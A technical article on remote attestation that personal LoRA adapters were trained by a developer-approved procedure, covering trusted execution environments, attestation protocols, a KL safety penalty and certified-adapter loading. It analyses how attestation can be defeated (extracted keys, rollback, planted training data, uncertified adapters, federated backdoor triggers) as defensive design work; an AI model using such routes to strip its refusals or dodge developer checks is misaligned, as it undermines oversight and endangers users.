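# Remote attestation that personal model training followed an approved procedure

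## Personal adapters, trusted hardware and remote attestation

Remote attestation of personal model training is a proposed safeguard for language models that adapt to one person. A phone or laptop trains a small add-on to the model, called an adapter, on its owner's messages, notes and corrections. The model's developer sees neither the data nor the adapter, but receives a short statement, signed with a key inside the processor, that identifies the training program the device ran and the settings it used. If these match a program the developer has approved, the developer has some reason to expect the adapted model to still behave as intended.

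The proposal combines low-rank adaptation with remote attestation. Low-rank adaptation, introduced in 2021, reduced the computing resources needed to adapt a large model. Remote attestation is older. According to *Platform Attestation in Consumer Devices*, by Niemi, Nayani and colleagues, it was first used on smartphones mainly to assure sellers of copy-protected media that nobody could extract the decryption keys from a handset. Supporters of attested training disagree about whether it should run on the user's own device or on a server with similar hardware. Critics object to any device that reports on its owner.

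### Adapters

A language model computes with large tables of numbers called weight matrices, several to each layer. The base model is the set of matrices that the developer trained, before any adaptation to one user. Changing every number in it for every user would produce a second full-sized model each time. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, left the base model alone and trained a small correction beside it. For a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the adapted matrix is

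$$W = W_0 + BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and the rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. An input $x$ comes out of the adapted matrix as $W_0x + BAx$. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. Since $B$ starts at zero, the adapter has no effect at all until training begins. The method rests on a guess that adapting a model takes only a simple change, one of low rank, and the guess did well: on GPT-3, a rank of one or two could be enough where the full rank was 12,288.

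A rank-$r$ adapter for a matrix with $n_{in}$ inputs and $n_{out}$ outputs has $r(n_{in} + n_{out})$ parameters (*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, 2023). For example, a model of width 3,072 with 28 layers has roughly the shape of a three-billion-parameter model. Adapting two square matrices in each layer at rank 16 takes 16 × (3,072 + 3,072) = 98,304 parameters per matrix, or about 5.5 million for all 56 matrices. At 16 bits each, these parameters take up 11 MB. The original matrices hold about 528 million parameters, so the adapter is about one percent of their size. This is a realistic size for a personal adapter. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) tested one with 4.19 million parameters per user.

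An 11 MB adapter file is easy to copy and replace. Hu and colleagues count it as an advantage that an operator can swap one adapter for another in moments, or add $BA$ into $W_0$ so that no separate adapter remains. Both options make it harder for a developer to know which adapter a device is running.

A personal adapter can be produced without training on the device. Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, regard ordinary gradient training as computationally prohibitive on a phone. They use a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. It takes examples of the user's writing and produces an adapter on the device without a training loop. Sui and colleagues go further, sharing nearly everything between users and fitting only eight numbers per person. Designs like these would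 presumably leave a developer with less to verify, because the developer can test the shared parts in advance. Gradient training is harder to verify because it runs for many steps over data that nobody else sees.

### Why a developer would worry

Developers usually train a chat model to refuse certain requests. Those refusals depend on the same matrices that an adapter modifies, and ordinary adapter training does nothing to protect them because it rewards the model only for matching the user's data. Personal training can therefore weaken refusals, as researchers have found in experiments. *CSULoRA* (2026) corrects an adapter after training, using the difference between a model's weights before and after alignment as a rough guide to which changes are safe. In tests with deliberately harmful training data, it substantially reduced the success of attacks and kept most of the adapter's usefulness.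 Repairing an adapter, or checking that the repair worked, requires access to the adapter.

Personalization researchers want both safety and privacy, but these goals conflict. *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization* (2026) recommends that a personalized model keep obeying safety constraints regardless of the user's prompt. It also recommends access controls on stored adapters, with each adapter limited to one user. A developer who respects those controls cannot test whether the personalized model still obeys the safety constraints. Attestation is meant to get around this problem by checking the training procedure instead of the trained model.

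The approved procedure is the exact training code, data filter, settings and safety constraints that the developer has authorised. The data filter is a program that removes disallowed examples before training. The safety constraints are parts of the procedure meant to preserve the base model's refusals and other safe behaviour.

### Trusted execution environments and measurement

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that runs code isolated from the rest of the machine. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group of chip makers, cloud providers and software developers, defines a TEE as an environment that provides assurance that outsiders cannot view the data in use, alter that data, or alter the code (*A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing*, 2022). Outsiders include the system administrator, the operating system and anyone with physical access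 to the hardware.

Many PCs also contain a simpler component, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which can help to show that the machine started up in a known state. According to a paper from Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), this guarantee lasts only until unknown software runs. On a personal laptop, that may happen within minutes. A TEE's assurances cover only the program inside it, but they are meant to hold whatever else the machine is running.

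Isolation alone doesn't let a distant developer check which program is running in the TEE. For that, the processor takes a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of the code and settings loaded into the TEE. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing a single character changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same one. *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing* (Anati, Gueron and colleagues, 2013) describes how this works in Intel's SGX, an early TEE whose protected regions are called enclaves. While an enclave is loading, the processor logs the contents, position and security flags of every memory page, then computes a 256-bit hash of the log. If the developer has packed the whole approved procedure into one program, this hash identifies all of it, and a copy with the data filter removed produces a different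 hash.

The log closes before the program's first instruction runs, so the measurement doesn't cover what the program later reads, such as the user's messages, or what it produces. To cover these, SGX gives the program a 256-bit field in the report, enough for one hash. A training program can put the hash of the finished adapter there.

According to Russinovich, Fournet and colleagues in *Confidential Computing Proofs*, the signed report establishes only that a TEE started with this code and configuration, and that the code later requested a signature on this message. To conclude that the message is true, a developer must also know the code and be confident that it would put an adapter's hash in that field only if it had just trained that adapter by the approved method.

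Training may also have to stop when the owner picks up the phone and resume the next night. A TEE loses its contents when the program ends, so the program has to save its partial results on the ordinary disk, which the operating system controls. Sealed storage protects these results by encrypting them. According to Intel, the processor derives a key unique to the chip and the program's identity, so no other chip or program can decrypt the file. Anati and colleagues also describe sealing to the program's signer, which lets an updated version read what the old version saved.

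Sealing does not guarantee that the file is the latest version. *Mixed Fault Tolerance Protocols with Trusted Execution Environment* (2022) describes the rollback attack, in which a malicious operating system returns a properly sealed but outdated file. A training program could then resume from last week's state without detecting the rollback. A hardware counter that only counts upward can prevent this on platforms that have one.

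### Roles, certificates and nonces

Remote attestation uses a hardware-backed signature to prove to a distant party what code a TEE is running. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, published a common vocabulary for it in January 2023 as RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The three roles that matter most are the attester, which is the device that produces the attestation report; the verifier, which checks the report against expected values; and the relying party, which acts on the verifier's result, for instance by granting or refusing access.

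In personal training, the attester is the user's phone or laptop, and the relying party is the developer. The developer also has to supply the expected measurements, since only it can decide which training programs it approves. The developer could act as the verifier too, but Niemi and colleagues surveyed five attestation systems on consumer devices, from Microsoft, Samsung, Google, Huawei and Apple, and all five relied on a central verification service run by the device maker or the operating system supplier. A developer who builds on such a service also has to trust the verdict of the company that runs it.

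Anyone can generate a key and sign a false report with it, so the verifier has to know that the attestation key, which signs reports, belongs to genuine hardware. It establishes this by checking a chain of certificates. Usually, the private half of the attestation key never leaves the chip, and the maker signs a certificate for the public half. The key that signed this certificate has its own certificate, and so on up to a root key that the verifier has stored in advance. The verifier checks each certificate in the chain, and also checks whether the maker has revoked any of the keys or certificates, meaning declared them no longer valid.

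The last component is a nonce, an unpredictable number that the verifier generates for a single exchange. Without it, a device could keep sending the same good report forever.

Suppose now that a phone has finished training an adapter, and that the developer's app loads only adapters that the developer has registered. In the arrangement that Birkholz and colleagues call the background-check model, with the steps inside the device borrowed from SGX, the exchange runs like this:

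1. The phone contacts the developer's service and asks to register an adapter.
2. The service asks the verifier for a nonce and passes it on to the phone.
3. An ordinary app on the phone hands the nonce to the training program in the TEE. The program writes a short manifest containing the nonce and the adapter's hash. It then requests a report with the hash of that manifest in the spare field.
4. The processor combines this field with the program's measurement and signs both with the attestation key.
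5. The phone sends the report, the manifest and the certificates to the service, which forwards them to the verifier without interpreting them.
6. The verifier follows the certificates up to the maker's root key, looks for revocations and checks the signature. It confirms that the manifest matches the report and contains the right nonce. Then it compares the measurement with the developer's list of approved programs.
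7. The verifier returns a result to the service, with an expiry time.
8. If the result is good, the service registers the adapter's hash, and the app loads the adapter.

These messages are small and contain neither the user's data nor the adapter itself. According to Russinovich and colleagues, a compressed SGX report is about 2,355 bytes and takes a laptop 27 milliseconds to check, regardless of the length of the computation.

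The nonce proves that the signature is recent, but the training may be much older. Birkholz and colleagues note that a device may have produced the values in a report long before it signed them, so an adapter trained in March can appear in a report signed in June.

### Confidentiality and integrity

A TEE provides both confidentiality, meaning that nobody outside it can read the computation, and integrity, meaning that nobody outside it can alter the computation.

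Much of the interest in TEEs is about confidentiality. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026), for example, describes a cloud service that has to protect both a client's data and somebody else's proprietary adapter on the same machine. Confidentiality matters less on the user's own phone, because the owner can already read the messages that the adapter learns from. A developer may want to keep the base model's weights secret, but that is a separate aim. Here the developer needs integrity, which means knowing that the data filter ran, that the safety constraint stayed in place and that nobody substituted a different result.

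The distinction matters because one large family of attacks on TEEs, side-channel attacks, extracts secrets from timing, memory traffic or other by-products of a computation. In the Confidential Computing Consortium's textbook example, a chip does an extra operation for each 1 in a secret key, and an attacker who records the chip's power consumption can read off the whole key. An attacker who watches a training run this way learns about the data without changing anything.

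Some researchers have designed around this. *Sealed-Glass Proofs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) uses transparent enclaves. *Aggregation Service for Federated Learning* (2022) explains that the term assumes the machine's operator can see all the code and data inside, and that only attestation and signing still have to work. An attested training program on its owner's phone could work under that assumption.

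But signing an attestation report requires a secret key. *Trustworthy AI using Confidential Federated Learning*, by Guo, Pietzuch and colleagues, states that the integrity of TEEs holds even against side-channel attacks. This is true if the attacker only observes the training, but an attacker who recovers the attestation key can sign a report for training that never took place. *Proof of Unlearning* (2022) more accurately states that even a transparent enclave must keep its signing key confidential, and that side-channel attacks that steal such keys also break integrity. The developer can therefore tolerate considerable leakage from the training program, as long as the attestation key stays secret.

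### Three cases

How much the hardware has to withstand depends on where the threat to the safeguards comes from.

In the first case, a well-meaning user trains an adapter on years of private messages, and the adapter accidentally loses some refusals. There is no attacker, so the app would have run the approved procedure with or without a TEE. An attestation report adds little beyond confirming that it did, though this might catch a bug or an outdated version. A procedure that preserves refusals would help this user, but attestation cannot provide one.

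TEEs are, however, designed to protect against tampering by other software on the device. The Confidential Computing Consortium counts software attacks, including those on the operating system, among the threats a TEE should address. Guo and colleagues note that when many devices train a shared model, a malicious participant can add poisoned examples, change labels, alter the updates, or skip the training altogether. A malicious app or a compromised operating system could try the same on a personal adapter.

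The input is the weak point, because software that cannot alter the training program may still plant false messages in the history that the program reads. Guo and colleagues have each participant commit to a dataset in advance by publishing its hash, which prevents changes during the run. They concede that this does not stop anyone from supplying bad data from the start.

The hardest case is an owner who wants to remove the safeguards, because the adversary then holds the hardware. Devices have been protected against their owners before. Niemi and colleagues mention copy-protected media and the secrets that identify a mobile subscriber, and Birkholz and colleagues name the phone user as a common example of someone who must not be able to extract the attestation key. But an owner has unlimited time alone with the device. The Confidential Computing Consortium expects TEEs to resist basic physical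 attacks, such as reading out chilled memory chips or tapping the connections between components. It excludes sophisticated attacks that need long or invasive access, such as scraping a chip open or probing it under an electron microscope. Its stated goal is to make attacks uneconomic, which is weaker than making them impossible. Birkholz and colleagues observe that a verifier may sensibly trust a machine on its own premises and distrust devices in other people's hands.

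This owner may not need to attack the chip. A person can train an adapter by the approved procedure, register it, and then run a different one, if any software on the device will load it. A report constrains an unwilling owner only where something the owner wants, such as the developer's app or an online service, will not work without it. If the owner does extract the attestation key, the damage can extend beyond one phone, because anyone with a copy can sign reports for as many adapters as they like until the maker learns of the theft and revokes the key.

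## The case for attesting training on the user's own device

On-device attestation would show the developer only that the approved procedure produced a particular adapter. Everything else, including the adapter, would stay on the phone. Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) note in *Federated Learning in Practice* that a dishonest service provider could analyse individual users' model updates and infer private details from them. A personal adapter is this kind of update, since nobody averages it with anyone else's. A developer who asked for a copy to test its refusals would also be asking for information about the messages used to train it.

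Daly and colleagues work at Google on federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model on their own data and send only their changes to a server. They write that "even verification of client-side work can be difficult". Outsiders can inspect the code if it is open source, but it is hard to establish that a given phone is running it. Daly and colleagues are mainly concerned that users and auditors cannot confirm the system's privacy, but a developer who wants to know what a phone did faces the same obstacle. Their goal for 2025 onwards is for phones and servers to check each other's code by remote attestation.

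A federated learning server can at least inspect the updates it receives and discard the odd ones. This works poorly when users differ, because honest updates from unusual users are hard to tell apart from malicious ones. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, simulated 100 devices training an image classifier while attackers tried to plant a hidden trigger in it. In one test, where each device held pictures from only half the classes, five published defences still let the trigger work on between 28% and almost 100% of test images. The trigger never worked under the paper's proposed scheme, Sentinel, which accepts an update only with an attestation report on how the device computed it.

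Personal adapters are an extreme case of this problem because each one is meant to differ from the others, and the developer receives no update to screen. Attestation would add a check that works even if the adapter looks unusual and nobody inspects it.

### Attesting properties of a model

A developer can learn from a bare measurement which program ran, but also wants to know whether the adapter came from a certain base model by the approved procedure. Property attestation links the measurement to that property. A trusted authority lists the measurements that correspond to a property, and a verifier that finds the signed measurement on the list concludes that the property holds. The developer is the natural authority for personal adapters. Asokan's *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations* traces the idea of property attestation to a 2004 paper by Sadeghi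 and Stüble on ordinary computing platforms.

*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) applied property attestation to machine learning to make model cards verifiable. A model card is a short public description of a model, its training and its test results, and readers normally have to take the provider's word for it. Laminator trains the model inside an SGX enclave, where a script hashes the training data, the model's architecture, the settings and the finished model. The enclave then obtains one signature over all the hashes. The enclave's measurement covers the script and the machine-learning library it uses, so a provider cannot change either undetected.

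Laminator hashes each file while reading it into protected memory, which guarantees that the training uses the bytes that were hashed. If the script instead hashed a data file and then opened it again for training, a malicious operating system could swap the file in between.

Laminator can also attest properties of the finished model. A separate enclave runs the model on a test set and signs the accuracy together with the hashes of the model and the test set. Since the model's hash also appears in the training report, a verifier can conclude that the model trained this way achieved that accuracy. Duddu and colleagues do the same for fairness and robustness to deliberately misleading inputs.

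This suggests that the TEE could also test a personal adapter by sending the adapted model a fixed set of harmful requests and signing the refusal rate. This would give the developer some evidence about the adapter as well as the procedure, without giving them a copy of the adapter. The test would reveal one number about the user's model, or a single bit if the TEE signed only a pass or fail.

Attestation added very little to the training time in Duddu and colleagues' experiments. They trained six small models on census records, face photographs and film reviews. The highest overhead was 0.32%, for a model that took 11 seconds to train. For the larger of the two face models, hashing and signing added 1.4 seconds to almost eleven hours. Attesting an accuracy figure added at most 0.35%. Only single predictions had large overheads, from about 40% to almost 4,000%, because a signature took around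 30 milliseconds and the smallest model's predictions took less than one millisecond. Training avoids this problem because each run needs only one signature.

However, the baseline was the same work already running inside an enclave, so these percentages leave out the slowdown from the enclave itself, which may be the largest overhead. Training a language model on a phone is also a much heavier job than the eleven-hour run, which trained a network of 15 million parameters on about 12,000 thumbnail photographs, using a server processor without a GPU.

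Laminator also requires the verifier to know which enclave measurement may support which claim. In the prototype this mapping sits in the verifier's code, though Duddu and colleagues suggest that a trusted endorser could issue certificates for it. Computation can't establish some claims, such as whether a dataset has a legitimate source, so the verifier needs an outside certifier for those. Nobody could certify a user's private messages in this way, so the data filter would have to take the certifier's place. Duddu and colleagues also note that attestation guarantees which computation took place but not that it was correct, so reports would still pass verification if the approved filter had a bug.

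### From classifiers to language models

Laminator handles only small classifiers. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to language models in *PAL*M*, using a confidential virtual machine on an Intel server and an NVIDIA H100 GPU that can attest its own configuration. They trained adapters for three models of roughly four to eight billion parameters on 52,000 examples. The report on such a run contains hashes of the original model, the settings, the dataset, any earlier adapter and the result. It also covers the tokenizer, which splits text into the units that the model reads. Another kind of report shows that one dataset is the output of a given program run on another dataset. A developer needs this report to know that a filter ran.

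Hashing and signing increased training time by 0.1% to 2.3%. For the smallest model, with 3.8 billion parameters, the extra time was about 17 seconds in a run of nearly three hours. The baseline again included the TEE, so these figures leave out the TEE's own overhead. The experiment shows that attested adapter training works for models of a suitable size, but it used a computer with 512 GB of memory and a 94 GB GPU, so it doesn't show that a phone could do it.

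One of their techniques would be useful on a phone, where protected memory is likely to be scarce. Training usually reads examples in random order, and a large dataset may have to stay on a disk that the operating system controls. An ordinary hash of the examples as they arrive would depend on the order. Chantasantitam and colleagues instead hash each example $d_i$ together with its position $i$ in the dataset, and multiply the results modulo a large prime $q$:

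$$H(D) = \prod_i h(d_i \,\|\, i) \bmod q$$

The symbol $\|$ means the two are joined end to end. A product is the same in any order, so random sampling doesn't affect it, but altering an example or moving it to another position does. This cut the dataset's memory use from about 87 MB to 4 MB but added around 2.4 milliseconds per example.

An alternative to trusted hardware is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a verifier check that a computation was done correctly without seeing the private inputs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) uses such proofs to show that an adapter came from a declared training program and a dataset that the trainer had committed to in advance. Checking the final proof takes less than 200 milliseconds, but producing it takes between 16.8 and 31.2 seconds for every training step. A run of 1,500 steps would need 7 to 13 hours of proving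 on top of the training. A TEE has the advantage of producing only one signature, at the end, however long the run.

Akgül and colleagues object that TEEs alone cannot establish which data a trainer used or whether the updates followed the declared policy, and they recommend combining TEEs with zero-knowledge proofs. Hashing the inputs inside the TEE addresses much of this objection, as long as the whole run stays there. Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, though, it still requires trusting the processor.

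### A protocol built from published parts

The protocol below combines parts taken mainly from Laminator and from Chantasantitam and colleagues' system, neither of which implements the whole protocol.

1. The developer publishes hashes of the training program, the base model, the data filter and the settings. The settings file holds everything adjustable, including the adapter's rank, the number of training steps, a list of safety prompts and the weight of the safety constraint.
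2. The phone requests a nonce from the developer's service, starts the training program in its TEE and passes it the nonce.
3. The program reads the base model, the filter and the settings into protected memory, hashing each as it reads.
4. The program runs the filter on the user's examples and keeps those that pass.
5. The program trains the adapter under the safety constraint.
6. The program hashes the finished adapter and writes a manifest. The TEE signs the manifest's hash together with the program's measurement.
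7. The developer checks the signature, the nonce and the hashes. If they match the published values, the developer signs a certificate for the adapter's hash.
8. The runtime, which is the software that runs the model for the user, hashes every adapter before loading it and refuses any that lacks a valid certificate.

Writing $n$ for the nonce, $W_0$ for the base model, $F$ for the filter, $T$ for the settings and $\theta$ for the adapter, the manifest is

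$$M = n \,\|\, h(W_0) \,\|\, h(F) \,\|\, h(T) \,\|\, h(\theta)$$

and the signature is $\mathrm{Sign}_k(m \,\|\, h(M))$, where $m$ is the program's measurement and $k$ is the attestation key. With 32 bytes for each item, the manifest is 160 bytes long.

Here the nonce shows that the training, not just the signature, is recent. The approved program accepts a nonce only at the start and keeps it until it writes the manifest, so training must have begun after the developer issued the nonce. Zhang and colleagues similarly issue a new nonce for every round of training. If training stops partway, the program must save the nonce along with its partial results.

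The manifest omits a hash of the user's data, which Chantasantitam and colleagues would include. A plain hash would let the developer tell when two adapters came from the same data, and confirm a guess about a very small dataset. The developer mostly needs to know that the filter ran, which the program's measurement and the filter's hash already establish.

The protocol assumes that the whole run fits inside the TEE. Daly and colleagues put the practical limit for federated training across phones at 10 to 20 million parameters, and considered billions infeasible even with methods like low-rank adaptation. An adapter with 5.5 million parameters is below that limit, but training it still requires running the base model. Where the TEE is too small, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) and *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) leave the heavy computation outside and have the TEE recompute parts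 of it as a check. *ExclaveFL* (Guo and Paverd, 2024) instead gathers signed evidence during the run.

### The safety constraint

Step 5 could use many different constraints. A simple one adds a penalty to the training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{user}}(\theta) + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

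The first term measures how badly the adapted model predicts the user's own text. In the second term, $S$ is the fixed list of safety prompts, and $p_0$ and $p_\theta$ are the probabilities that the base model and the adapted model assign to possible responses to a prompt. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts relative to the first.

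At the start, the penalty is zero. Suppose that the base model refuses a dangerous request with probability 0.98, and that training on the user's messages has lowered this to 0.60. If the only possible responses are refusing and complying, the divergence is

$$0.98 \ln\frac{0.98}{0.60} + 0.02 \ln\frac{0.02}{0.40} \approx 0.42$$

If every safety prompt shifted this much and $\lambda$ were 2, the penalty would be 0.84. The shift would then lower the total loss only if it reduced the user's loss by more than 0.84. The penalty therefore makes training less likely to remove refusals but does not rule it out, and whether it preserves them in practice is an empirical question.

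Attestation ensures that training included the penalty. If an owner set $\lambda$ to zero or replaced the safety prompts with harmless ones, the hash of the settings file would change, and the developer would refuse the certificate.

### One adapter from start to finish

Suppose a phone has a three-billion-parameter model and 4,300 messages written by its owner. One night, while the phone is charging, it requests a nonce and starts the training program. The filter removes 300 messages, leaving 4,000. The program makes three passes over them in batches of eight, for a total of 1,500 steps, and produces an 11 MB adapter. The TEE signs the manifest, and the phone sends a few kilobytes to the developer, which returns a certificate. In the morning, the runtime hashes the adapter, confirms that the hash matches the certificate, and loads the adapter.

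| The developer sees | The developer does not see |
|---|---|
| that the approved program, base model, filter and settings were used | the messages |
| the adapter's 32-byte hash | the 11 MB adapter |
| certificates for the phone's attestation key | which messages the filter removed, or how many |
| the account and network address that sent the request | what the adapted model writes |
| how long the phone took between nonce and report | how well the adapter works for its owner |

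The developer therefore learns slightly more than the fact that the procedure ran. The elapsed time may reveal roughly how much the owner writes, unless the settings fix the number of steps. The certificates may also let the developer recognise the phone again.

If a malicious app replaces the adapter file after training, the file's hash no longer matches the certificate and the runtime does not load it. If the app swaps the filter for one that passes everything, the manifest contains the wrong hash. But if the app plants fifty false messages in the owner's history a week before training and they pass the filter, every check succeeds.

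Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes (2024), in *Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy*, show how to close this gap for small sensors. In their system, SLAPP, a reading can enter the training data only through a sensing function whose execution the device can prove. The training function accepts only data stored this way, and the remote verifier never sees the data. A similar system on a phone would have to protect the path from the keyboard or the messaging app to the stored history, which involves much more code than reading a sensor. It also wouldn't stop an owner from typing the false messages by hand.

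### Loading only certified adapters

In the last step of the protocol, the runtime checks that the adapter in use is the one in the report. Without this check, an owner could obtain a certificate for one adapter and run another. The check also lets the developer recall adapters. If the developer discovers that an old version of the filter was faulty, it can withdraw the certificates of every adapter trained with that version, without having seen any of them.

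The idea of hardware that runs only approved models is older than personal adapters. *DeepAttest* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a way for device makers to control how customers used their hardware. The maker trains a hidden fingerprint, specific to one device, into some of a model's weights. When a model starts, a program in the device's TEE extracts the fingerprint, compares it with a stored copy, and stops the model if even one bit differs. Checking once every hundred images slowed the models by an average of 7.2% on a processor with SGX. The average on GPUs was 4.4%, but this was simulated because no GPU had a TEE yet.

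DeepAttest also repeats the check while the model runs, either when a timer fires or when the operating system detects a change in the model's memory. Otherwise an attacker could load an approved model and modify it afterwards. A runtime that checked adapters only at loading time would be open to the same attack unless it kept them in protected memory.

The fingerprint would not suit personal adapters, because the maker has to train it into each model and here the developer never has the adapter. The developer could instead certify the adapter's hash, which can be signed without having the file. Chen and colleagues also openly stated their commercial purpose, which was to make customers buy marked models from the device provider. The same lock can protect a model's refusals or its maker's revenue, which is one reason some people object to having it on their devices.

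The rule that only certified adapters load also depends on the runtime, which is more software on the owner's phone. If the base model's weights are public, the owner can download them, add any adapter and run the result in a program that doesn't check for certification. The rule then applies only to people who choose the developer's app. To enforce it on anyone else, the developer has to withhold something that uncertified software needs.

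One candidate is the base model, whose weights the developer could encrypt, releasing the key only to a runtime that has attested itself. An owner who cannot read the weights cannot attach an unapproved adapter to them or compute the gradients normally needed to train one. But the TEE must then keep the weights secret, which exposes the scheme to side-channel attacks. If anyone extracts and publishes the weights, the scheme can no longer enforce the rule for that model.

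The developer could instead withhold a service, such as a larger cloud model that the phone calls for difficult requests, unless the runtime provides a fresh attestation report before each session. This makes it easier to recover from a breach, since the developer can change the conditions of access at any time, but it doesn't restrict what the owner does offline. A developer who releases open weights and runs no service can use the protocol to inform users about their own adapters, but not to restrict what users do.

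### When the owner can break the hardware

A determined owner may be able to break the TEE and forge reports. Supporters can concede this objection and still defend the proposal for the other two cases, well-meaning owners and malicious software.

For the well-meaning owner, the benefit is small, and an ordinary app that logged its version number could provide most of it more cheaply.

The reply is much stronger for malicious software, and the published experiments mostly test this case. Zhang and colleagues built Sentinel for devices that attackers have compromised remotely. Training runs as a normal program while a recorder in the TEE logs which parts of the code execute and how important variables change. On Raspberry Pi computers, this increased training time by 9% to 20% and memory use by less than 1%, and the server checked each report in a few milliseconds. However, the models were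 small, and Sentinel assumes that some of the privileged software outside the TEE is also trustworthy. The tests covered attacks that hijacked the program or replaced its updates, which the recorder is designed to detect, but not false data planted before training began.

The security assumptions of these systems closely match the supporters' reply. Chantasantitam and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes all exclude physical attacks or decline to defend against them. Their results support using attestation to defend against malicious software, but give no reason to expect it to hold against an owner with tools and time.

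The cases are not completely separate, though, because an owner's attack on their own phone can endanger other users. If someone extracts an attestation key from their phone and publishes it, malware on another person's phone could use the key to sign a false report for a poisoned adapter, and the developer would certify the adapter. The developer could prevent this by accepting reports for each account only from the key that the owner's phone first enrolled. But then the developer could recognise every phone each time it trained, and users would lose some of the privacy that on-device training was supposed to give them.

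## The case for training personal adapters on attested servers

A developer who doubts a phone's attestation can train the adapter on a server instead. The phone encrypts its owner's messages and uploads them, and only an approved program in a server TEE can decrypt them. The program trains the adapter and sends it back.

The main advantage is that the owner never handles the hardware that signs the report, so a thief would have to get into a data centre before stealing the attestation key. Servers also have more memory and faster processors than phones. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) gives two practical reasons for using TEEs only on Google's servers: few user devices had suitable ones, and the code on the phone has to fit into existing apps, some of them proprietary.

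The phone checks the server's attestation report before sending anything, so the server is the attester and the phone is a relying party. The developer can use the same kind of report to learn which program trained the adapter. This is most useful to developers who rent machines from another company, since a developer who runs the server already knows which program it started.

On a server, the TEE must provide confidentiality as well as integrity, whereas integrity was enough on the phone. A side-channel attack that reveals the training data therefore harms the user.

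### How a phone decides to trust a server

Google built Confidential Federated Computations to compute statistics and train shared models on data from many phones. A program called the key service runs in a server TEE and holds the decryption keys for everything the phones upload. Each phone checks the attestation of only this program, which then checks the attestations of all the others.

Each upload carries an access policy, a file that specifies which programs may process the data, with which settings and how many times. As Eichner and colleagues and Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, describe it, the process runs like this:

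1. Google publishes the source code of the key service and the processing programs. It also records the key service's software and the access policy in a public, tamper-resistant log.
2. The key service starts in its TEE, generates a pair of keys, and signs the public one with a key tied to its attestation report.
3. The phone downloads the public key, the report and the access policy. Any ordinary server can deliver these, because the phone verifies them itself.
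4. The phone checks that the report comes from genuine hardware and that the log contains both the key service's software and the policy. If a check fails, it uploads nothing.
5. The phone encrypts the data with a fresh key and encrypts that key with the service's public key, binding the access policy to the result. It uploads everything to ordinary storage.
6. Hours or days later, a processing program starts in another TEE and presents its own report to the key service.
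7. The key service compares this report with the policy. If they match, it releases the decryption key and records the use.
8. The program processes the data. Intermediate results leave the TEE only in encrypted form, and the final result leaves unencrypted only after the privacy protection that the policy requires.

The log prevents a split-view attack, in which the operator shows most users a harmless program and a few users one that copies their messages. Anyone can compile the published source and check that the hash matches the log, but somebody still has to read the code to find out whether the program is harmless.

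The key service keeps its record of past uses in the same memory as the keys. An operator who restarted the service to erase the record would also lose the keys, and nobody could read the data again. Several copies of the service run at once so that a single crash doesn't lose the keys.

This record also protects against rollback attacks. Suppose a training program releases a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206. The key service lets it resume from the state saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, but not from an earlier state.

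Eichner and colleagues exclude physical attacks on the TEE hardware from their threat model, and their first version doesn't defend against side channels. Cheu and colleagues also assume that the chip maker and the service provider do not collude.

### What Google and Apple run on attested servers

Google's statistical deployments use differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect a published result. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. An algorithm $M$ is differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

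$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger privacy, and $\delta$ allows for a tiny chance of failure. Ignoring $\delta$, an $\varepsilon$ of $\ln 3$ means one person's data can make a result at most three times as likely. For an $\varepsilon$ of 10, the factor is about 22,000.

Both values come from Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android, which needs to learn new words without revealing private ones. In the older method, each phone added noise to its own data before uploading it. This took weeks and guaranteed only an $\varepsilon$ of 10 per device per day against a server that inspected individual uploads. Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025), in *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, moved the counting into TEEs, where the program adds noise once, to the totals. They found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in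 two days, with an $\varepsilon$ of $\ln 3$ per device per week.

The second deployment analyses transcripts from the Recorder app on Google's Pixel phones, for users who have turned on a setting to help improve the app. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes a system that runs Gemma 3, an open model with four billion parameters, in a confidential virtual machine on an AMD processor. Gemma sorts the transcripts into topics, such as reminders or business meetings, and Google receives only noisy counts, with an $\varepsilon$ of 1 per user. Analysts can change Gemma's instructions freely, because even a question aimed at one person produces only a noisy count. But Cheu and colleagues explain that the system protects each upload separately, so a guarantee per user depends on how often each phone uploads. The system runs only on CPUs and handles batches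 of up to about 100,000 inputs, according to Tandon's *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*.

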